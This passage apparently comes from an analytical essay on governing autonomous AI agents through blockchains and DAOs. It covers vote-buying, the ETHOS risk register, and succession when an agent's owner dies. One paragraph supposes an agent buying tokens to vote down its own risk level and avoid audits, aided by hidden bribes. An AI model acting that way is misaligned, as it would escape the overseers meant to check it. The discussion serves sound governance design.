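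On a blockchain, contestability conflicts with non-domination. Letting voters revise a rule allows someone to buy the votes to change it, while making the rule permanent leaves later users under the power of whoever wrote it. An expiry clause doesn't solve this problem. If a safety rule lapses unless voters renew it, an opponent may not need to buy a majority, because low turnout alone could prevent the renewal.

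The closest thing to a test came when some block builders refused Tornado Cash transactions. Their filtering was voluntary rather than required by Ethereum's rules, and it failed because other builders still included the transactions. Writing a filter into the rules would need the agreement of most validators, users and developers, and Ethereum's community did not agree even to rescue the Parity wallets. A rule about agents would also be harder to enforce than a rule about listed addresses, because a blockchain has no way to detect whether a person or a program signed a payment.

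Qu and colleagues suggest milder measures. Cloud companies could watch for customers who buy computing in unusual, automated patterns, and websites could require proof that a human is present before sensitive steps. Companies already do some of this to fight spam and fraud, so governments could extend it without creating new institutions or involving a token vote. These measures would miss agents on private machines and burden people with good reasons for privacy.

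### DAOs that oversee AI agents

A more ambitious plan would make DAOs the supervisors. Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, propose a system called ETHOS, built around a global register of agents. It would sort them into four levels of risk:

| Risk | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare, mass surveillance, manipulation | Complete ban, severe penalties |
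| High | Medical diagnosis, courts, financial management | Strict oversight, audits, continuous monitoring |
| Moderate | Teaching, customer service | Disclosure to users, checks for privacy and bias |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, recreation | Self-certification |

DAOs would take part in oversight, a decentralized court system would settle disputes, and agents would operate through special legal entities with limited liability and compulsory insurance. The plan would also use "soulbound" tokens, which their owners cannot sell, and zero-knowledge proofs to show compliance without exposing private data. Two of the five authors work for a DAO. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has tested the system it describes.

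ETHOS would have trouble with the agents that are hardest to control. A DAO can remove a banned agent from a register, but it can't switch off the agent's machines, and it can't collect "severe penalties" unless there is somebody to pay them. The plan depends on hosts, customers and governments treating the register as binding.

It would also be the most exposed to capture of these proposals if the DAOs used ordinary token votes. If turnout were as low as it usually is, an agent's owner could avoid an expensive audit by buying enough tokens to win the vote and reselling them afterwards. A rich agent could buy the tokens itself and vote on its own risk level. Soulbound tokens would prevent the purchase, but the owner could still bribe their holders, and Austgen and colleagues' Dark DAO prototype suggests such bribes could stay hidden.

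Security councils and vetoes, which Allen and colleagues describe in ordinary DAOs, would also offer some protection here. Founders could also draw the voters by lot or give each verified person one vote. Both methods require reliable proof of who is human, so the supervisors would need the kind of identity check that the agents were designed to avoid.

### Agents whose owners have died

An owner's death can leave an agent with nobody in control, even if nobody intended that. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* and *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* explore this problem through speculative design. No government or court has tried such rules.

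In the United States, a human agent generally loses the authority to act for someone on learning of that person's death. Software isn't an agent in this legal sense, but it could follow a similar rule by default. Once it had good evidence that its owner had died, it would stop taking on new work, finish or hand over what it had begun, and transfer its money to the estate. A developer could build this in with a regular check that the owner is alive, though a long illness or a lost password might trigger these steps by mistake.

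An executor could enforce the rule only with the right access. The estate may legally own the wallet, but the executor cannot move the money without the key. Canceling a hosting account in the dead owner's name would be easier. If the agent rents machines with its own funds, the executor may not find them.

Lawmakers have dealt before with people who want to control property after they die. The traditional English rule against perpetuities limits how long a person's instructions can keep the ownership of property unsettled, usually to the lifetime of someone already living plus 21 years. Several American states have relaxed or abolished the rule, partly to attract trust business, the same kind of competition that worried LoPucki. A similar limit for agents would end their authority unless a living person renewed it.

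Leaving the agent to a DAO would solve the problem of succession, but anyone could then buy control of it. A trust is safer, because trustees owe a legal duty to the purpose the owner set and a court can replace them. Ayrey planned a similar arrangement for Truth Terminal. A trust would work after an owner's death only if the trustees already had the keys, the hosting accounts and permission to shut the agent down.
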